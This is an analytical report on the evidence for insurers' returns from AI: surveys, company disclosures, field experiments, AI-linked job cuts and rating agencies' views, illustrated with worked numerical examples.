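There is little direct evidence that insurers that track AI returns more also earn more. The top tenth of insurers in Capgemini's survey track their experiments far more often than the others, and their revenue grew 21% faster. But Capgemini measured that growth from 2021 to 2024, before the survey, and successful insurers can more easily afford tracking. Capgemini also defined the top group partly by whether insurers link AI investments to business results, so its members would be expected to track more.

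Light tracking is reasonable for a tool that is cheap, easy to cancel and unlikely to affect what customers pay or receive. Many insurers that spend less than $500,000 a year on AI may own mostly such tools, and calculating a full ROI for each would be a waste. An insurer should track returns consistently when a system is expensive, requires a long contract, or influences prices or claim payments. Light tracking would be much harder to defend at an insurer that spends 1.9% of its revenue on AI.

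## What gains have been measured so far?

Many insurers report that AI saves their staff time, but very few have shown that it improved their profits. Most published claims of gains are executives' opinions. Some companies have given investors dollar figures, usually without a baseline to check them against. Controlled trials of AI in insurance work seem to be rare.

### What executives and underwriters report

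In AM Best's survey, 63% of the companies that had implemented AI reported a small improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, and another 11% reported a significant one. For efficiency, meaning a better expense ratio and more automation, 49% reported a small improvement and 10% a significant one, Insurance Journal reported. Each question combines two outcomes that can change separately. If employees enjoy using a writing assistant but produce no more than before, the company can still truthfully report a small improvement in "productivity and satisfaction".

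Few respondents were very confident that they could measure AI's ROI, so most of these answers are probably impressions. Without records, a manager would notice if claims took half as long to process, but could hardly tell a 3% improvement from none.

In AM Best's survey, 78% of respondents said AI had had no impact on premium growth, according to Risk & Insurance, so at most 22% could have seen a rise. But in Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights* (2026), 52% of insurance executives reported revenue growth from AI, half reported lower costs, and 62% reported better insights for decisions. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026, 100 of them in insurance. The respondents were finance, technology or operations chiefs, or managers who report directly to top executives.

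With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 52% is about 10 points, so chance can't explain a 30-point gap between the two surveys. Some of Grant Thornton's respondents may have credited AI with growth that would have happened anyway. Premiums at American property and casualty insurers grew by 5.2% in the first half of 2025, according to Verisk, so most executives had some growth they could credit to AI. Grant Thornton also sells AI advice to insurers, and argues in the same report that they need better governance to protect these gains.

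*Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 350 senior commercial underwriters in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who used AI, 51% thought its greatest contribution was saving time on manual administration, and 21% said it had improved the quality of their decisions. The headline slightly overstates the result, since that 21% did see better decisions, and some of the 51% may have seen them too if respondents could choose only one greatest contribution.

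Cutting administration would free a limited amount of underwriters' time. It takes 17% of the average underwriter's week, and underwriters would like to cut it to 8%, according to hyperexponential's *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026). If AI achieved this at an insurer that spends 5% of premiums on underwriters' pay, the combined ratio would fall by a little under half a percentage point, and only if the insurer turned all the freed time into lower spending.

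hyperexponential, which commissioned the survey, sells software meant to support underwriters' judgment, so it benefits from a finding that other AI has mostly saved time. Its results also differ by rank. Among chief underwriting officers, 29% said AI felt fully integrated into their workflow, compared with 12% of senior and lead underwriters. If executives overrate the benefits of AI in the same way, Grant Thornton's figures are too high.

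For brokers, too, most of the evidence is opinion. In a 2026 survey published by the Insurance Institute of Canada, 35% of Canadian brokers rated AI highly for usefulness, up from 17% two years earlier. But 75% said their brokerage had not invested in AI. If the same brokers answered both questions, more than a quarter of the high ratings came from brokerages that had not invested, presumably because their staff used free chatbots.

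Krantz concluded from the Datos Insights survey that efficiency gains are real, but that insurers who think AI is giving them an edge are probably wrong. If every insurer lowers its expense ratio by one point, competition will probably push premiums down by nearly as much. An insurer can therefore become more productive and earn almost no extra profit.

### Do insurers that use more analytics earn more?

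WTW surveyed 59 insurers in the United States and Canada and compared their use of analytics with their financial results, so its findings depend less on impressions of the benefits. Between 2022 and 2024, insurers with more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios six percentage points lower than those of slower adopters, and their premiums grew three percentage points faster, Insurance Journal reported. On $1 billion of premiums, six points are worth $60 million a year. WTW has a commercial interest in this result because it provides analytics software and advice to more than 1,000 insurers, according to its *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026).

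Generative AI can't explain much of the gap, because Celent's yearly surveys suggest that most insurers weren't using it yet. Many of the analytics in WTW's survey were older tools, such as generalised linear models, a statistical method used for pricing, according to *WTW Survey Highlights Growing AI and Analytics Adoption by Insurers* (2026). The comparison is therefore of little help to an insurer deciding whether to buy a document reader in 2026.

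WTW also found that larger insurers used more analytics, and size alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose large insurers have a combined ratio of 95% and small ones 105%, whatever software they use. If four-fifths of the heavy users of analytics are large, but only one-fifth of the light users are, the two groups will average 97% and 103%. The heavy users will appear six points ahead even though analytics had no effect.

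Insurers that sell personal lines, such as car and home insurance, also used more analytics, which could explain the faster premium growth WTW found. American car insurers had recently raised prices steeply for several years, according to BCG (2026), which would have increased their premium growth regardless of their models. But the mix of business may also have hidden part of the difference in combined ratios, because personal lines had been unprofitable early in the period. Carrier Management reported that the personal insurance business at Travelers, a large American insurer, had combined ratios above 100% in the two years before 2024.

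Chance could also have affected the gap, since underwriting results varied a lot in these years. American property and casualty insurers together lost $22 billion on underwriting in 2023 and made $23 billion in 2024, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* (2026). If WTW had 20 insurers in each group, and their three-year combined ratios had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, as large as the gap.

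Well-run insurers may also buy more analytics. An insurer with a combined ratio of 92% can afford data scientists, and the managers who keep its costs down probably choose software sensibly. WTW could avoid this problem by following the same insurers for several years, as He and colleagues did with programmers, and checking whether combined ratios improve after insurers adopt a new model.

Even so, part of WTW's gap is probably real, because pricing models can affect the loss ratio much more than a tool that speeds up paperwork. But an insurer with a better pricing model gains partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose two car insurers each cover 500 careful drivers, who each cost $800 a year in claims, and 500 careless ones, who each cost $1,200. Both charge every driver $1,100 a year, so both have a loss ratio of 91%.

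One insurer then builds a model that distinguishes the two kinds of driver. The insurer charges careful drivers $1,000 and careless ones $1,300, and every driver moves to the cheaper insurer. The insurer with the model now has all the careful drivers and a loss ratio of 80%, while its rival has all the careless ones and a loss ratio of 109%. A survey would find a gap of 29 points in favour of analytics. Yet total claims are unchanged, and the two insurers' combined profit before other costs has fallen from $200,000 to $100,000. So even a gap caused by analytics would overstate what the whole industry could gain.

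McKinsey, a consultancy that advises insurers on AI, measures gains by total shareholder return (the rise in a company's share price plus its dividends) instead of underwriting results. According to its report *The future of AI in the insurance industry*, the sector's AI leaders returned 6.1 times as much as its laggards over five years. Such a ratio can be large just because the laggards' return is close to zero. For example, leaders who returned 61% would have a ratio of 6.1 if laggards returned 10%, and 12.2 if laggards returned 5%.

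A single company can also have a large effect on a group's results. BCG found that one outlier significantly widened the gap between the best and worst performers in American personal lines, and that Progressive raised that group's return for 2021–2025 by four percentage points, to 17%. If McKinsey counted a similar company among its leaders, that company may explain more of McKinsey's ratio than AI does.

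As with WTW's survey, the causation could run the other way, since successful companies have more money to spend on AI. Share prices also reflect expectations, so investors may pay more for shares in an insurer known for AI before the AI has earned anything.

McKinsey also reports that insurers that rebuilt whole business functions around AI saw a "10 to 15 percent increase in premium growth". For an insurer growing by 5% a year, that could mean growth of either 5.5% to 5.75% or 15% to 20%. BCG says that leading property and casualty insurers have cut costs by about 20%. Both consultancies advise companies on such projects, and neither figure is much use without the companies' names and starting costs.

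Across all industries, Grant Thornton found that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. But companies tend to expand projects that seem to earn money and leave the rest as pilots, so in many cases the growth may have come before full integration.

### What companies have told investors

Companies' own figures should be better evidence, because a company has its own payroll, invoices and claims records. But few companies publish them. The research firm Evident Insights examined 30 of the largest North American and European insurers in 2025. Only 12 had disclosed an AI project with a tangible business outcome, and only Intact, Zurich and Aviva had disclosed a return in money, according to Invezz's *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?*.

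Companies also choose which results to announce. If an insurer runs 20 projects that have no effect on average, a few will still look successful by chance, and its chief executive is likely to mention those to investors.

| Company | Reported result | Baseline | Effect on the combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers (US) | A third fewer staff in claims call centres | Date not reported | Lowers the loss ratio by an unreported amount |
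| Travelers | 30% less handling time in personal insurance renewals (early results) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Travelers | Expense ratio of 28.5% in 2025 | 31.5% in 2016 | Three points, from all causes |
| Intact (Canada) | Benefit of more than C$200 million a year from AI models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Intact | 24% increase in quote processing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aviva (UK) | More than £60 million saved in motor claims in 2024 | Not reported | Not reported |

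Travelers gave its figures to analysts in January 2026, Carrier Management reported. Only the fall in its expense ratio has a clear baseline, but AI is just one of many possible causes. The expense ratio of the whole American property and casualty industry fell by a similar amount, from 27.7% in 2014 to 25.3% in 2024, according to AM Best figures reported by Carrier Management. Most of that drop came from the cost of acquiring business, and AM Best also mentioned remote work as a factor. If Travelers would otherwise have matched the industry's drop of 2.4 points, everything it did differently, including AI, would account for only about 0.6 points of its own drop. The comparison is rough because the years don't match and Travelers is part of the industry.

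An insurer's expense ratio can also fall while its expenses rise. Travelers' premiums grew by nearly 7% a year between 2016 and 2025, or by about 80% in total. Its expense ratio fell from 31.5% to 28.5%, so its expenses must have grown by roughly 65%. Travelers spent less per dollar of premium, but price increases alone can cause that. If an insurer raises its prices by 10% and nothing else changes, an expense ratio of 31.5% falls to 28.6%.

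The savings in the claims call centres don't appear in the expense ratio. Travelers' chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, pointed out that they lower the cost of handling claims, which is part of the loss ratio. They would be hard to see there too, because even a saving of $50 million a year would equal only about 0.2% of the more than $23 billion that Travelers paid in claims in 2025.

Generative AI may have played only a small part in those savings. More than half of Travelers' claims qualify for straight-through processing, and customers accept it about two-thirds of the time, suggesting that more than a third of all claims go through automatically. The company launched its AI voice agent, which takes new claims by phone, only days before Schnitzer spoke, so the agent can't have caused the earlier fall in staff numbers.

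Early in 2026, Travelers forecast an expense ratio of around 28.5% for the year, the same as in 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Travelers (TRV) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Travelers either didn't expect AI to lower the ratio or expected other costs to cancel the saving. It may be spending its savings on more technology.

The company's combined ratio improved to 86.8% in the third quarter, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Travelers profit edges higher as investment income sets a record*, attributes the higher profit to investment income and reserve releases, which are funds set aside for old claims that the insurer no longer expects to need. The American industry's combined ratio also improved, from 96.5% in the first half of 2025 to 92.7% in the first half of 2026, according to Verisk. A change of nearly four points in one year would hide the effect of most AI systems.

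Intact, a Canadian insurer, values the combined benefit of its nearly 600 AI models at more than C$200 million a year and has invested over C$500 million in technology, according to Coverager's *Intact scales AI, targets specialty growth*. Insurance Business' *Risk-based pricing and AI will decide P&C winners in climate change era* reports that Intact aims for more than C$500 million a year by 2030. For an insurer with C$20 billion of premiums, a benefit of C$200 million equals one point on the combined ratio.

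These figures are not enough to calculate an ROI. If Intact spread the C$500 million over five years, the annual cost would be C$100 million and the ROI would be 100%. But Intact also employs more than 600 specialists to build and run the models. If each costs C$150,000 a year, and the C$500 million doesn't include their pay, the annual cost rises to C$190 million and the ROI falls to

(C$200m − C$190m) / C$190m = 5%

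The true ROI could also be higher than 100%, because the C$500 million covers all kinds of technology and not just AI.

The benefit itself must be partly an estimate. MarketBeat reported that Intact's first aim for AI is to lower its loss ratio through pricing, customer selection and claims. To value a new pricing model, an insurer has to estimate what it would have earned with the old one. It can run the old model on the same customers and compare the prices, but it then has to guess which customers would have bought at those prices, so two competent actuaries could reach quite different answers. In November 2025 Intact put the benefit of using AI in pricing and risk analysis at about $150 million a year (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Intact is using AI to quote 20% more for speciality insurance lines*). The later figure of more than C$200 million could reflect real growth or just include more kinds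 of benefit.

Intact's generative AI tool for underwriters increased quote processing by 24% and filled in 56% of underwriting data fields automatically, Coverager reported. These figures measure activity rather than profit. If brokers accept the extra quotes as often as the old ones, and the new customers are no riskier, Intact gains a good deal of profitable business. If the extra quotes go to customers whom its underwriters used to ignore for good reasons, it may lose money. Intact will need a few years of claims data to find out which has happened.

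In November 2026 Intact reported that its third-quarter profit had fallen by 35% because of weaker underwriting, according to dpa-AFX's *Intact Financial Q3 Profit Falls 35%* (2026). The AI models may still have been worth as much as Intact claims, since profit might have fallen further without them, but shareholders can't check this from the company's accounts.

Aviva, a British insurer, introduced more than 80 AI models in its claims business. McKinsey reports that they cut the time to assess liability in complex cases by 23 days and reduced customer complaints by 65%. It also reports that Aviva told investors it had saved more than £60 million in motor claims in 2024. The fall in complaints is evidence that Aviva did not save this money by underpaying customers, which would probably have led to more complaints. But Aviva overhauled its whole motor claims operation, so some of the saving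 may have come from better working methods that needed no AI.

AIG's gain in extraction accuracy has a baseline, but it measures the tool's performance, not the money the tool saves. Brokers seem to have published even less than insurers, so the evidence on brokers' returns is mostly their own opinion of how useful AI is.

### Experiments inside and outside insurance

There seem to be few controlled trials of AI in insurance work. One reason may be that most insurers haven't deployed AI widely. The consultancy Bain surveyed 160 property and casualty insurers and found that 78% had adopted generative AI but only 4% had scaled it meaningfully across claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Generative AI in Insurance Claims Faces a Scale Problem* (2025). But insurers could run a trial without a full rollout by comparing staff who have the technology with staff who don't.

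The nearest example is *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment that used insurance material. Participants answered questions about insurers' published solvency reports or analysed a large insurance dataset. Some used applications running OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, while the control group had only a PDF or a spreadsheet. Two people graded each answer about the reports, so the researchers could check whether AI affected quality as well as speed.

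An insurer could use nearly the same design with closed claim files in place of solvency reports. But participants needed no background in insurance and received definitions of the terms, so the results may not apply to an adjuster with 20 years' experience, who already knows where to look in a file.

Other industries have run more trials. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews randomised trials with consultants, web developers and customer service agents, among others. Some took place in laboratories, where researchers can isolate the effect of AI, and others in workplaces, where they can observe how people use it. The customer service trials are probably the most relevant to insurance, because claims staff also answer customers' questions and solve their problems under time pressure.

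*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of an AI assistant for customer service agents at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and the agent could use, change or ignore the text. Customer ratings improved most for the agents who had the lowest ratings before the trial, and their chats became shorter. The agents who had the highest ratings saw their ratings fall, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem.

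If the same thing happened in a claims department, the insurer could lose money even though most of its adjusters improved, because experienced adjusters usually handle the largest claims. Suppose junior adjusters handle $10 million of claims a year and senior adjusters handle $40 million. An AI tool reduces the juniors' mistaken payments by 1% of the value of their claims, but increases the seniors' by 1% of the value of theirs. The insurer saves $100,000 on the juniors' work and loses $400,000 on the seniors'. Reporting results separately for junior and senior staff, and counting reopened claims as well as minutes saved, would be safer.

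Insurers sometimes report how many people use AI instead of what it achieves. Travelers, for example, told analysts that more than 20,000 of its employees use AI tools regularly. Usage can be a poor guide to benefits, especially if employees are under pressure to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. The company fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of average monthly pay. Many employees who had never used the assistant tried it, but 31% of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Among employees who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month.

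After complaints, the company lowered the target to 100. Headquarters announced the change in an informal memo, so some branches adopted it at once while others waited for confirmation, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. This natural experiment let the researchers compare branches with different targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales employees whose results the researchers could follow.

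Employees under both targets had the same assistant, so the 7% is not a gain from AI. More likely, salespeople regained time they had been spending on pointless queries. An insurer that sets a similar quota for its agents could report record AI use even as the quota reduces its insurance sales.

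## What is happening to insurance jobs?

Insurance employment in the United States is falling slowly, and several large insurers and brokers say that AI is one reason they need fewer people. Nobody has shown how many of the lost jobs AI replaced, and most insurers still expect to keep or add staff.

### Which companies have linked job cuts to AI

Acrisure, a Michigan-based broker, has announced two rounds of layoffs. The first, in October 2025, covered about 400 accounting jobs. The company had bought an AI platform in 2020, developed it further and was starting to automate much of the accounting in two North American divisions, according to Coverager's *Acrisure to lay off 400 employees*. In May 2026 Acrisure announced another 2,250 cuts, about 11% of its workforce, to be made in phases into 2027. Greg Williams, the chief executive, told employees in a letter that the decision was "driven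 by how work must evolve", FOX 17 reported. He also described client work that once took days or weeks and now takes minutes, according to Green (2026), in *AI is cutting insurance jobs*.

Chubb, one of the world's largest property and casualty insurers, plans a bigger but more gradual reduction. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that Chubb told investors in December 2025 it aimed to cut its headcount by around 20% over three to four years as it automated more work. Chubb has about 45,000 employees worldwide, so that would be roughly 9,000 jobs. In *Letter to Shareholders*, chief executive Evan Greenberg wrote that "we plan to reduce our global employee population significantly", and that normal staff turnover would help substantially.

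Turnover could account for Chubb's entire 20% reduction. Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Plan Modest Hiring Growth* (2026) reports that voluntary turnover at insurers averaged 7.6% a year in a July 2026 survey by The Jacobson Group, a recruitment firm, and Aon, a broker and consultancy. If Chubb's rate is similar and it replaces nobody who leaves, its workforce will shrink by 21% in three years (1 − 0.924³). Over four years, it could replace nearly three in ten of those who leave and still reach 20%.

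Marsh, the world's largest broker, is also relying on staff departures. Sellers (2026) reports in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs* that it has begun to "harvest some attrition". Executives say the savings will pay for new producers, the salespeople who bring in clients, while mid- and back-office roles shrink. Marsh's total payroll may therefore fall by less than its spending on mid- and back-office staff.

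Carrier Management reported that Travelers has a third fewer people in its claims call centres than before and planned to merge its four centres into two during 2026. Schnitzer declined to forecast headcount for the rest of the company. Travelers (2026) says it is training call-centre employees and moving them into other roles, so the company as a whole may have lost fewer jobs than its call centres.

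The broker Brown & Brown, which has about 23,000 employees, is introducing AI but does not plan to cut staff significantly. Its chief executive, Powell Brown, called AI "a growth tool rather than a cost-cutting exercise", according to *AI push won't trigger major layoffs* (Snape, 2026).

### What insurers expect

In AM Best's November 2025 survey, 37% of respondents expected to move employees to higher-value work and 31% expected no material change to staffing. If each respondent gave one answer, the other 32% includes everyone who expected cuts, and it may also include some who expected to hire or had no view.

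The Jacobson Group's *Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey, run with Aon, in which 49% of insurers planned to add staff over the next 12 months, 40% planned to keep the same number and 11% planned to cut. A year earlier, 14% had planned cuts. Automation was the most common reason among insurers planning cuts. The Jacobson Group earns its money from recruitment, so it benefits when hiring looks healthy.

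Insurers can also shrink their workforces without planning cuts, by not replacing people who leave. In the first survey of 2026, the share planning to hold staffing steady reached a 15-year high of 43%, Insurance Journal reported. In *AI reshapes insurance hiring as job openings hit decade low*, Snape reports that Jeff Rieder of Aon suggested many companies were limiting hiring while they worked out how much more their existing teams could do with new systems and AI tools.

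Hiring plans have also proved too optimistic. In July 2025 insurers expected their headcount to grow by 1.03% over the next year, but it grew by only 0.21%, Risk & Insurance reported. AM Best's respondents could also be too optimistic about redeployment, since they may not find enough higher-value work for the people they plan to move.

### What the official figures show

Insurers, agencies, brokerages and related firms in the United States employed 2.98 million people in January 2026, about 27,000 fewer than three months earlier, according to FRED's *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* (2026). *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026) reports that they lost another 6,300 jobs in August. Over the year to May 2026, employment fell 2.5%, according to an analysis by jobs website Glassdoor in Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring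 falls as insurers turn to AI*. The whole economy was still adding jobs, including 165,000 in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a general recession can't explain the decline.

Employment at insurance agencies, brokerages and related services also fell, by 1.3% in the year to January 2026, according to YCharts' *US Financial Activities, Insurance Agencies, Brokerages, and Related Services Employees* (2026).

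Employment can fall even when half of insurers plan to hire, because large companies employ so many more people. In the July survey, 62% of small insurers planned to add staff, but only 28% of large ones did. If nine small insurers with 200 employees each grow by 5%, and one large insurer with 10,000 employees shrinks by 3%, total employment falls by 210 even though nine of the ten companies have grown. The official count also includes brokers and claims firms, which the survey leaves out.

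Employment fell most steeply in the claims adjusting industry, by about 21% in a year, according to Glassdoor. This industry consists of outside firms that handle claims for insurers. The official figures count insurers' own adjusters under insurance carriers. Insurers call in the outside firms after disasters. The California wildfires struck in early 2025, and Greenberg noted that the hurricane season later that year was unusually light. The firms would probably have shed many jobs by May 2026 even without AI.

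The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections are a better guide to the occupation. The bureau projects that employment of claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators will fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035, but still expects about 21,600 openings a year as people retire or change jobs. According to the National Academies, the bureau generally assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and makes only conservative adjustments for new inventions. If AI automates claims work much faster than earlier software did, employment will fall by more than the bureau projects.

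The monthly official figures show little about underwriters and customer service staff because they sort employees by industry, not occupation. Insurers in the July survey expected staff to grow most in technology, underwriting and claims. Snape reported that Jeff Blair of The Jacobson Group thought accounting, call centres and data entry faced the greatest risk from AI. Those are the kinds of jobs that Acrisure and Travelers have cut so far.

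The evidence on entry-level claims hiring is conflicting. Sellers reports that insurers have reduced it while keeping senior adjusters, but in the July survey, claims was one of the two areas where entry-level hiring was most likely. Both could be true if insurers hire fewer claims trainees than they used to, but still more than in most other areas.

The World Economic Forum ranked claims adjusters, examiners and investigators 12th among the jobs it expected to decline fastest to 2030, according to the Insurance Institute's *This insurance role projected to be among the jobs in greatest decline* (2025). The forecast is global, so it can't show whether Canadian insurers employ fewer people than before, which would take Canadian payroll figures.

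### Why headcount is a tempting substitute for ROI

An insurer can count its employees every month, even if it hasn't recorded a baseline for its AI systems. Each job it cuts lowers its costs as soon as it has paid any severance. Jerry Theodorou of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Green that savings increase insurers' margins and, at listed companies, the share price.

Most of Chubb's planned saving may be salaries. Coverager's *Chubb lays out digital transformation plan* reports that the company expects to save about 1.5 points on its combined ratio. Chubb's property and casualty premiums were about $47.5 billion in 2025, so 1.5 points are worth about $710 million a year. Divided among 9,000 jobs, that is about $79,000 each, a plausible average for pay and benefits.

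Accounting choices can make such savings look better. Chubb leaves severance for its transformation programme out of core operating income, the profit measure it stresses to investors, because it doesn't consider the cost typical of its business. Core operating income will therefore reflect the savings on salaries but not the severance that made them possible. Shareholders can still find the cost elsewhere in the accounts. Severance and the expense of integrating acquisitions together came to $78 million in 2025, up from $39 million in 2024.

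Headcount also doesn't show how job cuts affect claim payments. The hypothetical claims tool described earlier saved 33,300 hours a year, about the work of 16 full-time adjusters. If the insurer cut 16 adjusters, its payroll would fall by $2.0 million. But if the remaining adjusters had less time to check invoices and overpaid by 0.5%, claim payments would rise by $3.0 million. The insurer could not detect a change that small, so it would report a saving while losing $1.0 million a year, before paying for the tool.

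Customers might wait longer as well. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is roughly proportional to

load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of their time that staff are busy. Suppose adjusters are busy 90% of the time, and the insurer cuts 5% of them because it expects AI to take over some of their work. If the AI takes over none of it, the load rises to about 95%, and the result of the formula goes from 9 to 18. Customers wait about twice as long, but the payroll shows only a 5% saving.

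Lost expertise takes longer to notice than savings on salaries. A company that shrinks through turnover doesn't choose who leaves, and its best adjusters may find new jobs most easily. Insurance Business has reported concerns that automation will remove the simple claims that new adjusters learn on. An insurer that stops hiring trainees in 2026 saves their salaries at once, but may not run short of senior adjusters until the 2030s.

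Moving work to contractors can make the saving look larger than it is. If an insurer replaces 50 call-centre employees, who cost $60,000 each, with an outside firm that charges $2.4 million a year, payroll falls by $3.0 million but total costs fall by only $0.6 million, none of it because of AI. There is no sign in the official figures that American insurers are shifting claims work to outside adjusting firms on a large scale, since employment at those firms has dropped. But those figures would not include jobs that move abroad.

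AI can also produce a return that doesn't show up in headcount. If it lets Brown & Brown serve 10% more clients with the same staff, the company will earn more without cutting jobs.

### Did AI replace the work?

When a company attributes job cuts to AI, AI may really be doing the work, or the company may have needed to save money anyway and chosen an explanation that makes it look modern. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart.

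| Evidence | If AI replaced the work | If the company would have cut anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The system was doing the work before the jobs went | The cuts came first, or the system was still in a pilot |
| Jobs cut | Mostly jobs whose tasks the system performs | Jobs in many departments, whatever their tasks |
| Work per remaining employee, at the same quality | Rises | Stays the same, or rises only with more delays and mistakes |
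| Later hiring | Few replacements or contractors | The company rehires or outsources |
| Similar companies without the AI | Cut fewer jobs | Cut about as many |

Acrisure's 400 accounting cuts fit the first explanation fairly well, because the company named a system, its task and the divisions that would use it. The 2,250 later cuts are harder to explain. Kevin Stipe, who runs a consultancy for insurance brokers, pointed out that Acrisure's North American business grew only 1% to 2% in 2025, excluding acquisitions, and that its debt put it under more pressure to improve its profit margin, according to Insurance Journal's *Acrisure to Cut 2,250 Employees, Citing Advances in Technology and AI* (2026). Both explanations could be partly right, since debt and slow growth may have determined how many jobs Acrisure had to cut, and AI may have determined which ones it could do without.

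Brown & Brown, another large American broker that is adopting AI, plans no major job cuts. This suggests that AI alone doesn't force a broker to cut staff. But the two companies differ in many ways, and the plans Powell Brown described could change.

Job cuts are poor evidence that a company's AI is earning a good return. The research firm Gartner found that about 80% of organisations that had tried or deployed autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, according to *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026). Those with strong returns had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative ones.

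Robert Hartwig, a former chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, also doubts that AI explains all of the industry's job losses. Sellers reported that Hartwig recalled pundits predicting agents would soon be obsolete when insurers began selling online in 1999. He expects the number of routine jobs to keep falling but sees lasting demand for people who can make difficult judgments.

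Acrisure could answer much of the question about its own cuts by publishing the number of client requests per support employee, client wait times, the number of clients who leave, and its spending on contractors for the year before the cuts and the year after.

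## What does AI mean for insurers' credit ratings?

AI has had little visible effect on insurers' credit ratings so far. Rating agencies mostly expect slow and modest changes for insurers, and see more danger for brokers that sell simple policies. Most companies don't consistently track their returns from AI, Recamara reported in October, so the agencies have few measured returns to consider.

### What a rating measures

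An insurer can have two kinds of rating. A financial strength rating is an opinion on how likely the insurer is to pay claims, and a debt rating on how likely it is to repay its lenders. Brokers pay no claims, so only debt ratings apply to them. Each step on an agency's scale, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. A one-notch downgrade can raise a company's borrowing costs, and an insurer may also lose clients who insist on a minimum rating.

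The rating agency Morningstar DBRS reviews insurers' claims-paying ability and balance-sheet strength, according to Insurance Business' *Morningstar DBRS*. KBRA, a smaller agency, also stresses strategy, risk management and the outlook for the business in its *Insurance Ratings*.

AI's savings are small compared with the losses an insurer must be able to survive. Suppose the insurer with $100 million of premiums and a $3 million underwriting profit has $60 million of capital, meaning assets beyond what it expects to owe. If AI lowers its expense ratio by one point, it saves $1 million a year, less than 2% of its capital. A terrible storm season that adds 15 points to its loss ratio would cost $15 million, a quarter of its capital.

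Global Reinsurance reported that Moody's based its stable 2026 outlook for property and casualty insurers on their strong earnings, conservative balance sheets and ample capital. Underwriting results also seem to explain most recent rating changes. *US P/C Insurers See Fewer Ratings Downgrades in H1 2026* (Howard, 2026) reports that American property and casualty insurers had far fewer downgrades and more upgrades in the first half of 2026, as their performance improved.

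### How AI could raise or lower a rating

AI can help an insurer's rating most directly by lowering costs, but insurers have to pay for the technology first. Mixides reported that Moody's expects many of them to run AI alongside their existing systems before they get the full savings.

Insurers may also have to share the savings with customers. Moody's expects this particularly in motor insurance, where products are similar and customers can easily switch. Suppose two insurers each have premiums of $100 million and total costs of $97 million. One uses AI to cut its costs by $2 million, and competition then pushes both insurers' prices down by 1.5%. The insurer with AI earns $3.5 million, only $0.5 million more than before. The other earns $1.5 million, half of what it used to, so it loses more from AI than the first insurer gains.

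More accurate pricing can help an insurer attract the customers who cost least to insure. But the same model may price every policy, so one error can affect the whole business. If a new model set all prices 3% too low, the error would eliminate the $3 million profit, and a liability insurer might not find out for years. Moody's noted that insurers have generally been cautious about using AI for core underwriting and reserving decisions, which limits both the potential gain and the risk.

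Most financial companies buy advanced AI and cloud computing from a few suppliers, and Moody's warned that this exposes them to outages and price rises, according to FStech's *AI is making big banks dependent on tech firms, Moody's says*. An insurer that has cut its claims staff would find it hard to go back to processing claims manually if its supplier's system failed.

Automation could also make lawsuits larger. A model that misapplies an exclusion could underpay thousands of customers, whereas an adjuster making the same mistake might underpay a hundred. Moody's thinks automated errors could attract more attention from regulators and consumers than manual ones do.

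Recamara explains in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* that cyberattacks can hurt insurers both through the cyber policies they sell and through their own systems. An attack on a large cloud company could bring in claims from hundreds of clients while the insurer's own claims system is down. In a report on cyber threats to financial companies, Moody's Ratings (2026) identified old, unpatched systems as the main weakness. Many insurers still depend on old systems.

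Insurers also invest their premiums, including in companies that build or use AI. Fitch, another large rating agency, sees a credit risk in lending to AI infrastructure and to industries that AI disrupts, TechNode Global reported. If an insurer with $200 million of investments had 5% in such loans, and the loans lost 30% of their value, it would lose $3 million, as much as a year's underwriting profit in the example.

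### Moody's view of insurers

Moody's Ratings expects AI's impact to "unfold gradually" and to be neutral to positive for insurers' credit. Brandan Holmes, a senior credit officer at the agency, gave this view at a media briefing on 8 May 2026, according to Insurance Post's *Moody's predicts slow and uneven AI impact for insurers*. The main benefits would come from more efficient operations and better execution in underwriting and claims, according to Insurance Business' *AI liability uncertainty and data centre risks test insurers*.

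In a report on banks, insurers and asset managers published on 28 July, Moody's found that measurable gains from AI were still modest and expected the benefits for insurers to be "material but incremental", according to Musselwhite (2026), in *Retail P&C most vulnerable to AI disruption within insurance sector*. In other words, AI could eventually make a real difference to insurers' finances, but through many small improvements.

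Insurers themselves expect faster change. Almost 60% of respondents to AM Best's survey thought AI would materially reshape their business models within one to three years (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best survey finds rapid AI uptake in insurance sector*). The two views may still be compatible, because an insurer can reshape its business without becoming more likely to pay its claims.

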